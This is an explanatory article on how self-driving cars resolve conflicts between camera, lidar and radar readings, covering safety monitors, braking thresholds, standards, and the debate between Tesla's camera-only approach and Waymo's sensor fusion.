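A car can also delay the decision and collect more evidence. At 20 metres per second, it travels 10 metres during another half-second of sensing. Whether that matters depends on how much room is left.

Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues (2023), in *The Safety Shell*, calculate how long a car can wait if it is prepared to brake harder later:

t = (1/v) × (v²/2a₁ − v²/2a₂)

Here v is the speed, a₁ is the preferred moderate deceleration and a₂ is the hardest deceleration the car can achieve. At 20 metres per second, braking at 3.5 metres per second squared takes 57 metres and braking at 8 takes 25 metres. The difference is 32 metres, which the car covers in 1.6 seconds. It can wait that long and still stop within 57 metres, but only by braking as hard as it can.

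In the motorway example, the car can wait up to 1.5 seconds and still stop in time by braking firmly, though it could have braked more gently if it had started sooner. If it waits half a second longer, it hits the lorry at 48 km/h.

Waiting helps only if new readings could change the decision. If low sun is blinding the camera, every new image may contain the same error.

Slowing down gently gives the sensors more time. If the car brakes at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the radar reports the object, it can put off firm braking for about 2.4 seconds instead of 1.5. If the object is a ghost, the car has slowed by about 17 km/h unnecessarily. Tesla drivers complained about slowdowns of this size, so even gentle braking would annoy people if it happened often.

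### Responses between carrying on and braking hard

A milder response has a lower threshold because it costs less when there is no obstacle. Suppose easing off costs f in that case and prevents a share s of the harm when there is one. It is better than doing nothing if

p > f / (f + sM)

If M is 99F, and easing off needlessly is a hundredth as bad as braking hard needlessly but prevents a tenth of the harm from a collision, the car should start easing off when the probability of a real obstacle reaches about 0.001. It should keep easing off and sensing until the probability reaches about 0.011, when hard braking becomes the better choice.

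A car can also slow down before any disagreement occurs. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of driving more cautiously for a short time when direct sunlight falls on the cameras. Slowing from 30 to 20 metres per second reduces the distance needed to stop under firm braking from 75 metres to 33.

Handing control to the driver works for a problem that develops slowly, such as a sensor drifting out of alignment, but not for an object four seconds ahead. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, calls a handover "problematic" because people become less attentive the longer they monitor an automated system.

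If the disagreement lasts, the car may have to end the journey in what engineers call a minimal risk condition, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder. Stopping where it is can be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel, as Törngren and colleagues mention, or on a railway crossing, which Hanselaar and colleagues add. The car therefore needs enough reliable sensing to reach a safer place, and it cannot pull over safely if its sensors also disagree about whether the hard shoulder is clear.

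### Turning disagreement into a fault signal

Software can also use disagreements to detect a failing sensor, but a single mismatch is weak evidence of a fault. At 20 frames per second, a check that accepts 95% of comparisons between two healthy sensors would still reject about one per second for each object.

A monitor can instead add up the squared distances d² over several frames. For one quantity, ten independent values from healthy sensors total less than 23.2 in 99% of cases. Suppose a slightly misaligned camera produces a d² of 3 in every frame. Each value passes the gate of 3.84, but the total after ten frames is 30, which exceeds 23.2 and reveals the problem. Real errors often repeat from frame to frame, so engineers would have to use recorded drives to set a looser limit.

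A disagreement between two sensors can reveal a fault without showing which sensor has it. If the camera places a car at 60 metres and the lidar places it at 52, the 8-metre difference could come from an error in either one. Both may be wrong, as Hanselaar and colleagues point out, because neither measures the truth directly. A radar reading of 52 metres would suggest that the camera is wrong, provided that the lidar and radar do not share an error.

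Earlier readings can sometimes take the place of a third sensor. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* suggests checking consistency over time when a camera and radar disagree and the disagreement alone doesn't show which is unreliable. If both sensors placed the car ahead at 53 metres a tenth of a second ago and the gap was closing at 10 metres per second, it should now be at 52 metres. A jump to 60 metres is physically impossible, so the sensor reporting it is probably wrong. This check misses errors that build up slowly, because each change between readings is small enough to be plausible.

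Comparing several objects also helps to identify the cause of a disagreement. If the camera and lidar disagree about everything in view, a sensor or its calibration is probably at fault, but a disagreement about only one van may be caused by a photograph printed on its doors.

### What ISO 21448 asks of designers

A camera blinded by low sun may be working as designed. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers dangerous behaviour caused by the limits of a function that is working normally, whereas ISO 26262 deals with faults.

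As Hanselaar and colleagues describe the process, developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, improve the function, and test it again to try to reduce the number of unknown weaknesses. In the motorway example, a stationary lorry in front of a low sun would be a triggering condition. Engineers might then improve the camera software, change how the fusion program treats a blinded camera, or restrict the car's speed in low sun.

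These weaknesses are common. Hanselaar and colleagues cite an analysis of supervised test drives in which such weaknesses accounted for 69% of disengagements of automated driving, compared with 14% for faults. They argue that testing during development can never find every weakness, so cars also need checks while they drive. *Connected Dependability Cage* raises the further difficulty that both standards presuppose exact requirements, when nobody can write down which pixel values make up a pedestrian.

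### The Safety Shell

The Safety Shell runs two or more complete driving systems, called channels, side by side. Each channel has its own model of the surroundings and plans its own path. A program called the arbiter then tests every planned path against every model. If channel 1 plans to drive through a spot where channel 2 detects a pedestrian, the arbiter treats that path as dangerous even though channel 1 detects nobody there.

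The arbiter can wait before reacting. It calculates the last safe intervention time, which is how long the car can follow its current path before emergency braking would come too late. When this time falls to the limit set for another channel, the arbiter switches to that channel. It makes an emergency stop only if no channel offers a safe path and almost no time is left. A false detection that disappears before the arbiter switches may not affect the journey.

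In one simulation, channel 1 placed a pedestrian well away from the road, while channel 2 placed the same person at the roadside, about to cross. The car was following channel 1's path and had 1.6 seconds left. The limit for switching to channel 2 was 1.5 seconds, so the arbiter waited another tenth of a second in case channel 1's output changed to match. When it didn't, the arbiter switched to channel 2 and the car continued safely.

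Hanselaar and colleagues compared the Safety Shell with other designs at 8 to 25 metres per second. The table covers tests in which one or two channels never detected a pedestrian or vehicle, and a test in which one channel falsely detected a pedestrian in the lane.

| Design | Collisions, one channel misses | Journeys completed, one channel misses | Collisions, two channels miss | Peak braking for ghost (m/s²) |
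|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 100% | 0% | 100% | Not tested |
| Second model triggers emergency stop | 0% | 0% | 100% | 8 |
| Planner avoids obstacles in either of two models | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Three models, one planner | 0% | 50% | 0% | 8 |
| Safety Shell, two channels | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.2 |
| Safety Shell, three channels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.2 |

The three-channel designs avoided every collision in these tests because the third channel always detected the object. The results show that the arbiter can use a correct channel, but they do not measure how often a third channel would be correct on a real road. Hanselaar and colleagues say they know of no way to measure how different the channels' weaknesses are.

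The car barely braked for the ghost object, presumably because it could steer around it. If a lorry had been in the next lane, the car might have had to brake. Planning was also easier than in real traffic, because the simulated channels accurately predicted other road users' movements for three seconds unless the test introduced an error.

The arbiter does not yet apply the braking threshold derived above. It multiplies the probability of a collision by its severity, but leaves out how likely the reported object is to exist. A doubtful radar detection therefore counts as much as a lorry that every sensor has tracked for several seconds. Hanselaar and colleagues suggest adding a measure of belief in each object, particularly when so many reported dangers surround the car that it cannot move.

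### Certified control

Certified control, a design from 2020, requires evidence that the road is clear before the car may proceed. The main driving software creates a certificate containing its proposed action and the sensor readings that support it. A small, separate monitor checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is insufficient.

Chow and colleagues chose this arrangement because a monitor can check evidence that other software has selected much more easily than it can interpret sensor data itself. In snow, a simple program that interpreted the data might brake whenever 10% of lidar points are close to the car, and so stop for snowflakes. If it waited for 90%, it could miss a motorcycle. Software good enough to tell snowflakes from a motorcycle would be too complex to verify.

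When the car is driving straight ahead, the certificate consists of lidar points from beyond the stopping distance. Each point shows that the laser's path to it was clear. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. One setting rules out obstacles at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 mph. It can therefore rule out a car but not a motorcycle.

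Chow and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car, dropping paper confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The driving software removed the confetti points, and the monitor accepted the remaining points as evidence of a clear lane. The researchers then altered the software to remove points from thin plastic cables as well, which represented fallen branches. This left a gap in the evidence, and the monitor rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software it checked.

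Another test combined a camera with lidar. The camera detected two strips of tape as lane markings, but one strip was on a raised platform. The monitor rejected both because the lidar points on that strip were above ground level. The same check might catch the error when a camera detects a bright reflection on a concrete barrier as a lane marking.

In the motorway example, a dense set of lidar points from beyond 120 metres would be strong evidence that the radar detection was a ghost. But when fog or distance thins out the lidar data, the monitor may reject a certificate for a clear road. In recordings from a full-size car, a camera-only version rejected correct lane markings because one line had faded or other cars hid them. The lidar monitor also cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. Chow and colleagues do not report how often the monitor would needlessly reject certificates,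 a figure needed to estimate how much the method would disrupt motorway driving.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

The Connected Dependability Cage compares the object lists of separate neural networks, but only inside a "safe zone" around the car's path, so the car doesn't react to a disagreement about a distant object in another lane. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance. A second monitor detects scenes unlike those in the training data. When either monitor raises an alarm, the car records the data and can switch to simpler software, stop, or request help from a remote operator.

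The researchers tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network detected points but did not assign them a class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the mismatch and the car made an emergency stop.

Stopping was sensible whichever network was right, because there was a box in the road. The test did not include a ghost obstacle, so it does not show how the monitor would handle needless alarms. With only two networks, the car also had no majority to follow and could only respond to the disagreement.

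In the second test, a person lay in the road. The other monitor flagged the unfamiliar posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the network with data from this encounter, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. They repeated almost the same scene, so the test does not show whether the network would recognise someone lying in a different position or place.

*Connected Dependability Cage* describes these tests as qualitative and gives no rates of missed or false alarms. The researchers had not yet tested the automatic switch to the simpler software.

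### Deliberate interference

People can also cause sensor disagreements on purpose. The review *SoK* (2026) explains that interference produces different kinds of error in cameras, lidar and radar, and recommends that fusion software check for inconsistencies between the sensors. This can reveal interference with one sensor, because its false data will often contradict data from the others. The car still has to work out which sensor to trust, and if it stops at every disagreement, an attacker can stop it by interfering with just one sensor.

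Cross-checking fails when the false data agree. In a simulation with 400 recorded scenes, *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) found that coordinated false evidence in camera and lidar data deceived a fusion network 85.5% of the time. The study did not attempt this with real equipment, which would be harder. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) notes that comparing radio messages from other vehicles with a car's own sensor data likewise works only if an attacker cannot falsify both.

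*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) therefore treats cross-sensor checks as a backup. Its priority is to protect each sensor's software and verify that the sensor is running an approved version. Certified control's digital signatures protect readings after they leave the sensor, but a sensor with compromised software could still sign false readings.

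## Whether removing lidar and radar makes a car safer

A carmaker can avoid contradictions between types of sensor by fitting only one type. Tesla's current cars drive with cameras alone, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that this makes them safer. In August 2025 he asked on Twitter "which one wins?" if lidar or radar disagrees with the cameras. He wrote that this ambiguity "causes increased, not decreased, risk", and that Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety. Landymore's *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety* quotes the posts and disputes them.

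### How an extra sensor can add risk

Musk's question is fair. Bayes' rule, a trained network and a majority vote can all resolve a disagreement incorrectly, and a car that brakes for an object that isn't there may cause a collision behind it.

Adding a radar could cause more crashes than it prevents. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a camera-only car has ten crashes per billion miles because it misses obstacles. Its engineers add a radar and make the car brake hard for anything the radar detects. This prevents nine of the ten crashes, but it also causes a million needless stops over the same distance, and one in 50,000 of those leads to a rear-end collision. That adds 20 crashes, so the total rises from 10 to 21.

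Now suppose better software removes 95% of the needless stops but prevents only seven of the original crashes. Three of the original crashes still happen and the remaining needless stops cause one more, for a total of four. The same radar can double the number of crashes or more than halve it, depending on how the software uses its detections.

At an event in 2019, Tesla gave other reasons for relying on cameras. According to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*, Andrej Karpathy, then the company's head of AI, argued that people drive using their eyes and that roads, signs and traffic lights are designed for vision. He called lidar a shortcut that gives "a false sense of progress".

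Cameras were also far cheaper. Miller estimates that a Waymo car carried more than $100,000 worth of sensors and computers in 2019, while Tesla's equipment added perhaps $2,000 to the price of a car. Because its equipment was cheap, Tesla could install it in every car it sold and collect data from all of them. By 2019 Tesla had over a billion miles of data, compared with about 10 million for Waymo.

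A cheaper system could save more lives than a safer, more expensive one if it were used on more journeys. For example, a system that prevents 40% of crashes on a tenth of journeys prevents 4% of all crashes, while one that prevents 80% on a fiftieth of journeys prevents 1.6%. This is a reason to make safety equipment affordable, but it doesn't show that removing a sensor makes a particular car safer. It also applies much more to lidar than to radar, which is cheap.

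### Tesla's removal of radar

Tesla was giving radar a larger role in its cars in 2016, but in May 2021 it began building the Model 3 and Model Y without radar. According to former employees cited in IT之家's *前特斯拉Autopilot负责人抨击纯视觉方案* (2026), a Chinese news report, engineers tried to talk Musk out of the change and he overruled them.

Musk argued publicly at the time that radar made Tesla's cars less safe. In private messages to the news site Electrek, he wrote that a very high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that "such a radar does not exist". He then clarified that he meant such a radar combined with cameras.

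The two statements are compatible, although Landymore treats the messages as proof that Musk was lying. A radar that cannot measure height may cause more trouble than it prevents, while a better one might help. But the messages undercut Musk's broader argument from 2025. If a good enough radar would improve the car, the problem was the radar's quality, not that two sensors can disagree. IT之家 notes that several high-resolution radars are now on the market, so the reason Musk gave in 2021 may no longer hold.

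### Three different claims

Musk's argument combines three claims that need different evidence: that sensor fusion can perform worse than the best single sensor, that it did in Tesla's older cars, and that it always will.

Fusion can do worse than a single sensor. HydraFusion, for example, scored lower with all its branches running than with radar alone, and a misaligned BEVFusion did worse than a good lidar-only network.

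Fusion may also have done worse in Tesla's older cars, since Tesla had described how its radar could mistake a bridge or a road sign for an obstacle. But switching to cameras alone did not obviously reduce needless braking, because some of the complaints that NHTSA collected began at about the time of the switch. Tesla was also changing its camera software then, so the complaints don't show that removing the radar caused the problem. A fair test would compare the same cars running equally mature software with the radar on and off. Tesla was well placed to run this test because it later turned off the radars in many of its cars.

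The claim that fusion must do worse is false. Let c be the camera data and r the radar data. Then

lowest expected harm using c and r ≤ lowest expected harm using c alone

because software that receives both can always ignore r. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whom Landymore quotes, makes a similar point when he writes that combining sensors gives a better estimate than any one of them. His reply is too strong as it stands, because real software may use the extra data badly.

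When sensors disagree, the software can weight each one by how reliable it is at that moment instead of always trusting the same one. Estimating that reliability is difficult, but a camera-only car has to do it for its cameras too.

### Errors that nothing contradicts

Removing lidar and radar ends their disagreements with the camera but doesn't correct the camera's errors. In the motorway example, if glare makes the camera miss the lorry, a camera-only car has no conflicting reading to make it slow down, and it reaches the lorry four seconds later.

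Landymore describes a crash that may have happened this way. A Tesla using Full Self-Driving, which the driver must supervise constantly, killed a 71-year-old woman who had got out of her car to help direct traffic after an earlier crash. Glare from the setting sun had partly blinded the Tesla's camera, and the car did not slow for the traffic stopping ahead. A lidar would probably have detected the stopped cars. An older radar would have helped less, because it has trouble telling stationary vehicles from other metal objects.

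Waymo's reply to the camera-only argument relies on individual examples. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports a talk in which Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai called lidar and radar "an additional safety net". He showed one video in which lidar detected people about to jump into the road when the cameras had not, and another of a woman about to step out from behind a stopped bus. The car avoided the people in both videos. Videos that a company selects can show that lidar sometimes helps, but not how often it helps or how often it causes needless braking.

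Waymo (2026) wrote in August that cameras "aren't enough" for safe driverless operation at scale, citing its experience over more than 200 million miles. Axios reports that when Waymo trained its models, visibility was far better with all three kinds of sensor than with one or more removed. This compares sensor sets directly, but it measures how well the car perceives its surroundings, not how often it crashes.

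In a talk that month, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, conceded that cameras are a reasonable choice for a car meant to assist human drivers or roughly match them, according to Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool’s Errand*. But he argued that for a car meant to be much safer than a person, the safety curve "flattens out way too early" if the sensing is weak.

For example, suppose a camera network misses 1,000 obstacles in a million because it fails to recognise them, and another 10 because the image contains no trace of them. Better software can reduce only the 1,000 recognition failures.

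| Camera software | Misses per million, camera alone | Misses per million, with a second sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1,010 | 1,001 |
| 10 times better | 110 | 101 |
| 100 times better | 20 | 11 |
| 1,000 times better | 11 | 2 |

The last column assumes that the second sensor detects nine of the ten invisible obstacles and, for simplicity, none of the others. The second sensor makes almost no difference at first, but it removes most of the remaining misses once the camera software is very good. Dolgov and Musk could therefore each be right about a different stage of development. How soon the curve flattens depends on how many obstacles are invisible to cameras, and the figure used here, 10 in a million, is only an assumption.

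Dolgov's example of an invisible obstacle was a pedestrian in a Phoenix dust storm, whom the lidar could identify when the cameras could barely see anything. But lidar does not always work in dust. Miller writes that in the 2005 desert race for self-driving vehicles, dust from the leading vehicle could obscure both the cameras and the lidar of the winning car, leaving the radar to detect metal obstacles.

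Sterling Anderson, General Motors' chief product officer, gave a similar reply in an interview with The Verge on 27 October 2026. He ran Tesla's Autopilot programme in 2015 and 2016. According to IT之家's *通用汽车自动驾驶保留雷达，高管称纯视觉是无视物理规律* (2026), he said that a camera-only car is bound to get into trouble in some situations because cameras, unlike radar, cannot see through thick fog or measure speed instantly. He added that radar is so cheap that there is no reason to remove it, and called the belief in removing it strange and contrary to physics.

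Anderson added that training cameras and lidar together makes the camera system improve faster. That supports putting lidar on the cars that collect training data, but not necessarily on every car a company sells. Mobileye's researchers would dispute the benefit if training together means feeding data from all the sensors into one network, because they argue that such a network learns to underuse the camera.

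### Slowing down when the cameras cannot see

A camera-only car can also deal with fog and glare by slowing down, as a careful driver would. If fog prevents its cameras from detecting anything beyond 30 metres, the car can still stop within that distance from 58 km/h, assuming it reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The trip takes longer, but the car need not be unsafe.

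This works only if the software recognises how far its cameras can see. Fog is fairly easy to detect because it makes the whole image pale, but glare may hide one lorry and leave the rest of the scene clear. Driving at 58 km/h on a motorway is also dangerous if the traffic behind is much faster.

Miller reports that NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. The agency asked whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving software can "detect and respond appropriately to reduced roadway visibility conditions". The investigation covered about 2.4 million Teslas from the 2016 to 2024 model years.

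A car could meet that standard without lidar by slowing down or handing over to the driver early enough, so the investigation does not test whether cars need lidar. Four crashes among 2.4 million cars also do not give a crash rate, because the comparison omits how many miles those cars drove in fog or glare.

Miller also cites two crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas using Autopilot struck white lorries crossing the road. Both happened before Tesla began removing radar, and the car in the first, the Williston crash, had a radar that did not prevent the collision. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about the effect of removing radar.

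### What fleet crash records can show

Waymo has the larger safety record. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is good evidence that a car with cameras, lidar and radar can be much safer than a person, but it does not show how safe the same car would be with only cameras.

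Tesla's driverless record is much shorter than Waymo's. Electrek (2026) reported in August that Tesla had confirmed 380,000 driverless miles in the year since it launched its robotaxi service, about as many as Waymo drives in a day.

Those 380,000 miles are too few to establish an injury-crash rate. Suppose comparable human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles. Over 380,000 miles, they would average 1.5, and a car that was 82% safer would average 0.3. A driver no better than the human average would have a 22% chance of having no injury crashes over that distance, so even a record of none would not show that Tesla's cars are safer than people. One or two injury crashes would not show that they are more dangerous either.

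More miles would narrow the uncertainty about each company's crash rate but would not show what causes the difference, because Waymo and Tesla differ in their software, maps, operating areas and years of driverless experience as well as their sensors. Thirumalai told Mathews that Waymo's system cannot be compared statistically with others because there are no comparable safety figures.

Cars with all three kinds of sensor also have very different safety records. Uber's test car in Tempe had cameras, lidar and radar. So did the cars of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that stopped operating after a serious accident in San Francisco and a failed attempt to relaunch. If the number of sensor types determined safety, these companies would have done about as well as Waymo.

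To isolate the effect of lidar and radar, a company would have to run otherwise identical cars with and without them, each using software trained for its own sensors. Suppose the cars with every sensor have 0.72 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human rate assumed above. If removing the radar doubled that rate, each group would have to drive about 34 million miles for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting an increase of only a fifth would take about 600 million miles per group.

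A company that believes radar prevents injuries could hardly justify such a trial on public roads. It can instead replay recorded drives with one sensor's data removed and count how often the car would have detected a hazard too late. This is much cheaper and puts nobody at risk, but other road users in a recording cannot react if the car behaves differently.

### Waymo on the highway

Musk also wrote that sensor ambiguity is why Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". At the time, according to Landymore, Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, but with an employee behind the wheel and no paying customers. Waymo later began carrying passengers on freeways without a driver, so the claim was wrong.

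On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. Fortune reports that the company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Its cars continued to run on city streets.

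Musk's explanation does not fit these incidents well. A car that drives around a police roadblock seems to have misinterpreted the situation, whether or not its sensors agreed about where the police cars were. Only the sensor records could rule out a disagreement. Weißenberg (2026) writes in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* that neither Tesla's camera-only cars nor cars with many kinds of sensor recognise unusual situations reliably.

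Aurora's driverless lorries are another counterexample. Miller lists Aurora, which Anderson co-founded, among the companies committed to sensor fusion. The Next Web's *GM says its autonomous cars will eventually be capable of running as robotaxis too* reports that Aurora launched the first commercial driverless lorry service in the United States, between Houston and Dallas.

### What regulators require

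A rumour spread in China in June 2026 that new national rules would ban camera-only systems from higher levels of automation. According to the rumour, Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over, would need cameras and radar, and Level 4 cars, which need no such help within their operating area, would also need lidar.

The rumour was false. Gasgoo's *L3 Mandate to Add Millimeter-Wave Radar* (2026) checked it against the draft of the standard, GB 44721, and found no requirement for any type of sensor. The draft sets performance limits. A car must be able to sense 9 metres to either side and a distance ahead that increases with speed, and it must compensate when weather or other conditions reduce what it can sense. The redundancy it requires is in steering, braking, power and control, so that a single fault cannot prevent the car from reaching a safe state. The suggested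 starting date is 1 July 2027.

Under rules of this kind, a camera-only car can qualify if it passes the tests, so the rules' effect on safety depends largely on what the tests include. Tests on a track in clear weather would show little about how the car handles glare or fog. A car that brakes too readily can also pass many tests for missed obstacles, unless the tests count needless stops too.

### Which carmakers have added or dropped sensors

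Carmakers are moving in both directions. Like Tesla, the Chinese company XPeng has switched entirely to cameras, and it has repeatedly denied that it will bring lidar back. One of its vice presidents publicly rejected the rumour about the Chinese standard, which would have blocked the company's approach.

General Motors plans to add lidar to the radar and cameras in its driver-assistance system, starting with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ. IT之家 reports that the company wants the car to keep driving on motorways even if the driver falls asleep. The car would warn the driver well before a handover, for example with a ten-minute countdown. If the driver did not respond, it would leave the motorway and park safely beyond the exit. Because such a car has to handle sudden glare or fog without the driver's help, it benefits more from a second kind of sensor than a car with an attentive driver does.

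Rivian also plans to add lidar. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June 2025 that Waymo's approach made more sense to his company than Tesla's because lidar still works where a camera is completely blinded, Fortune (2025) reported. Lidar does work when low sun blinds a camera, but often not in thick fog. At the time, lidar barely existed on passenger cars sold in the United States, according to InsideEVs' *Why GM Has A Long Way To Go On 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving* (2025).

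A company can save money by simplifying its sensors while keeping cameras, lidar and radar to check one another. Waymo (2026) describes its sixth-generation system, which uses all three, as a "streamlined configuration" that is cheaper than the previous one and can handle extreme winter weather.
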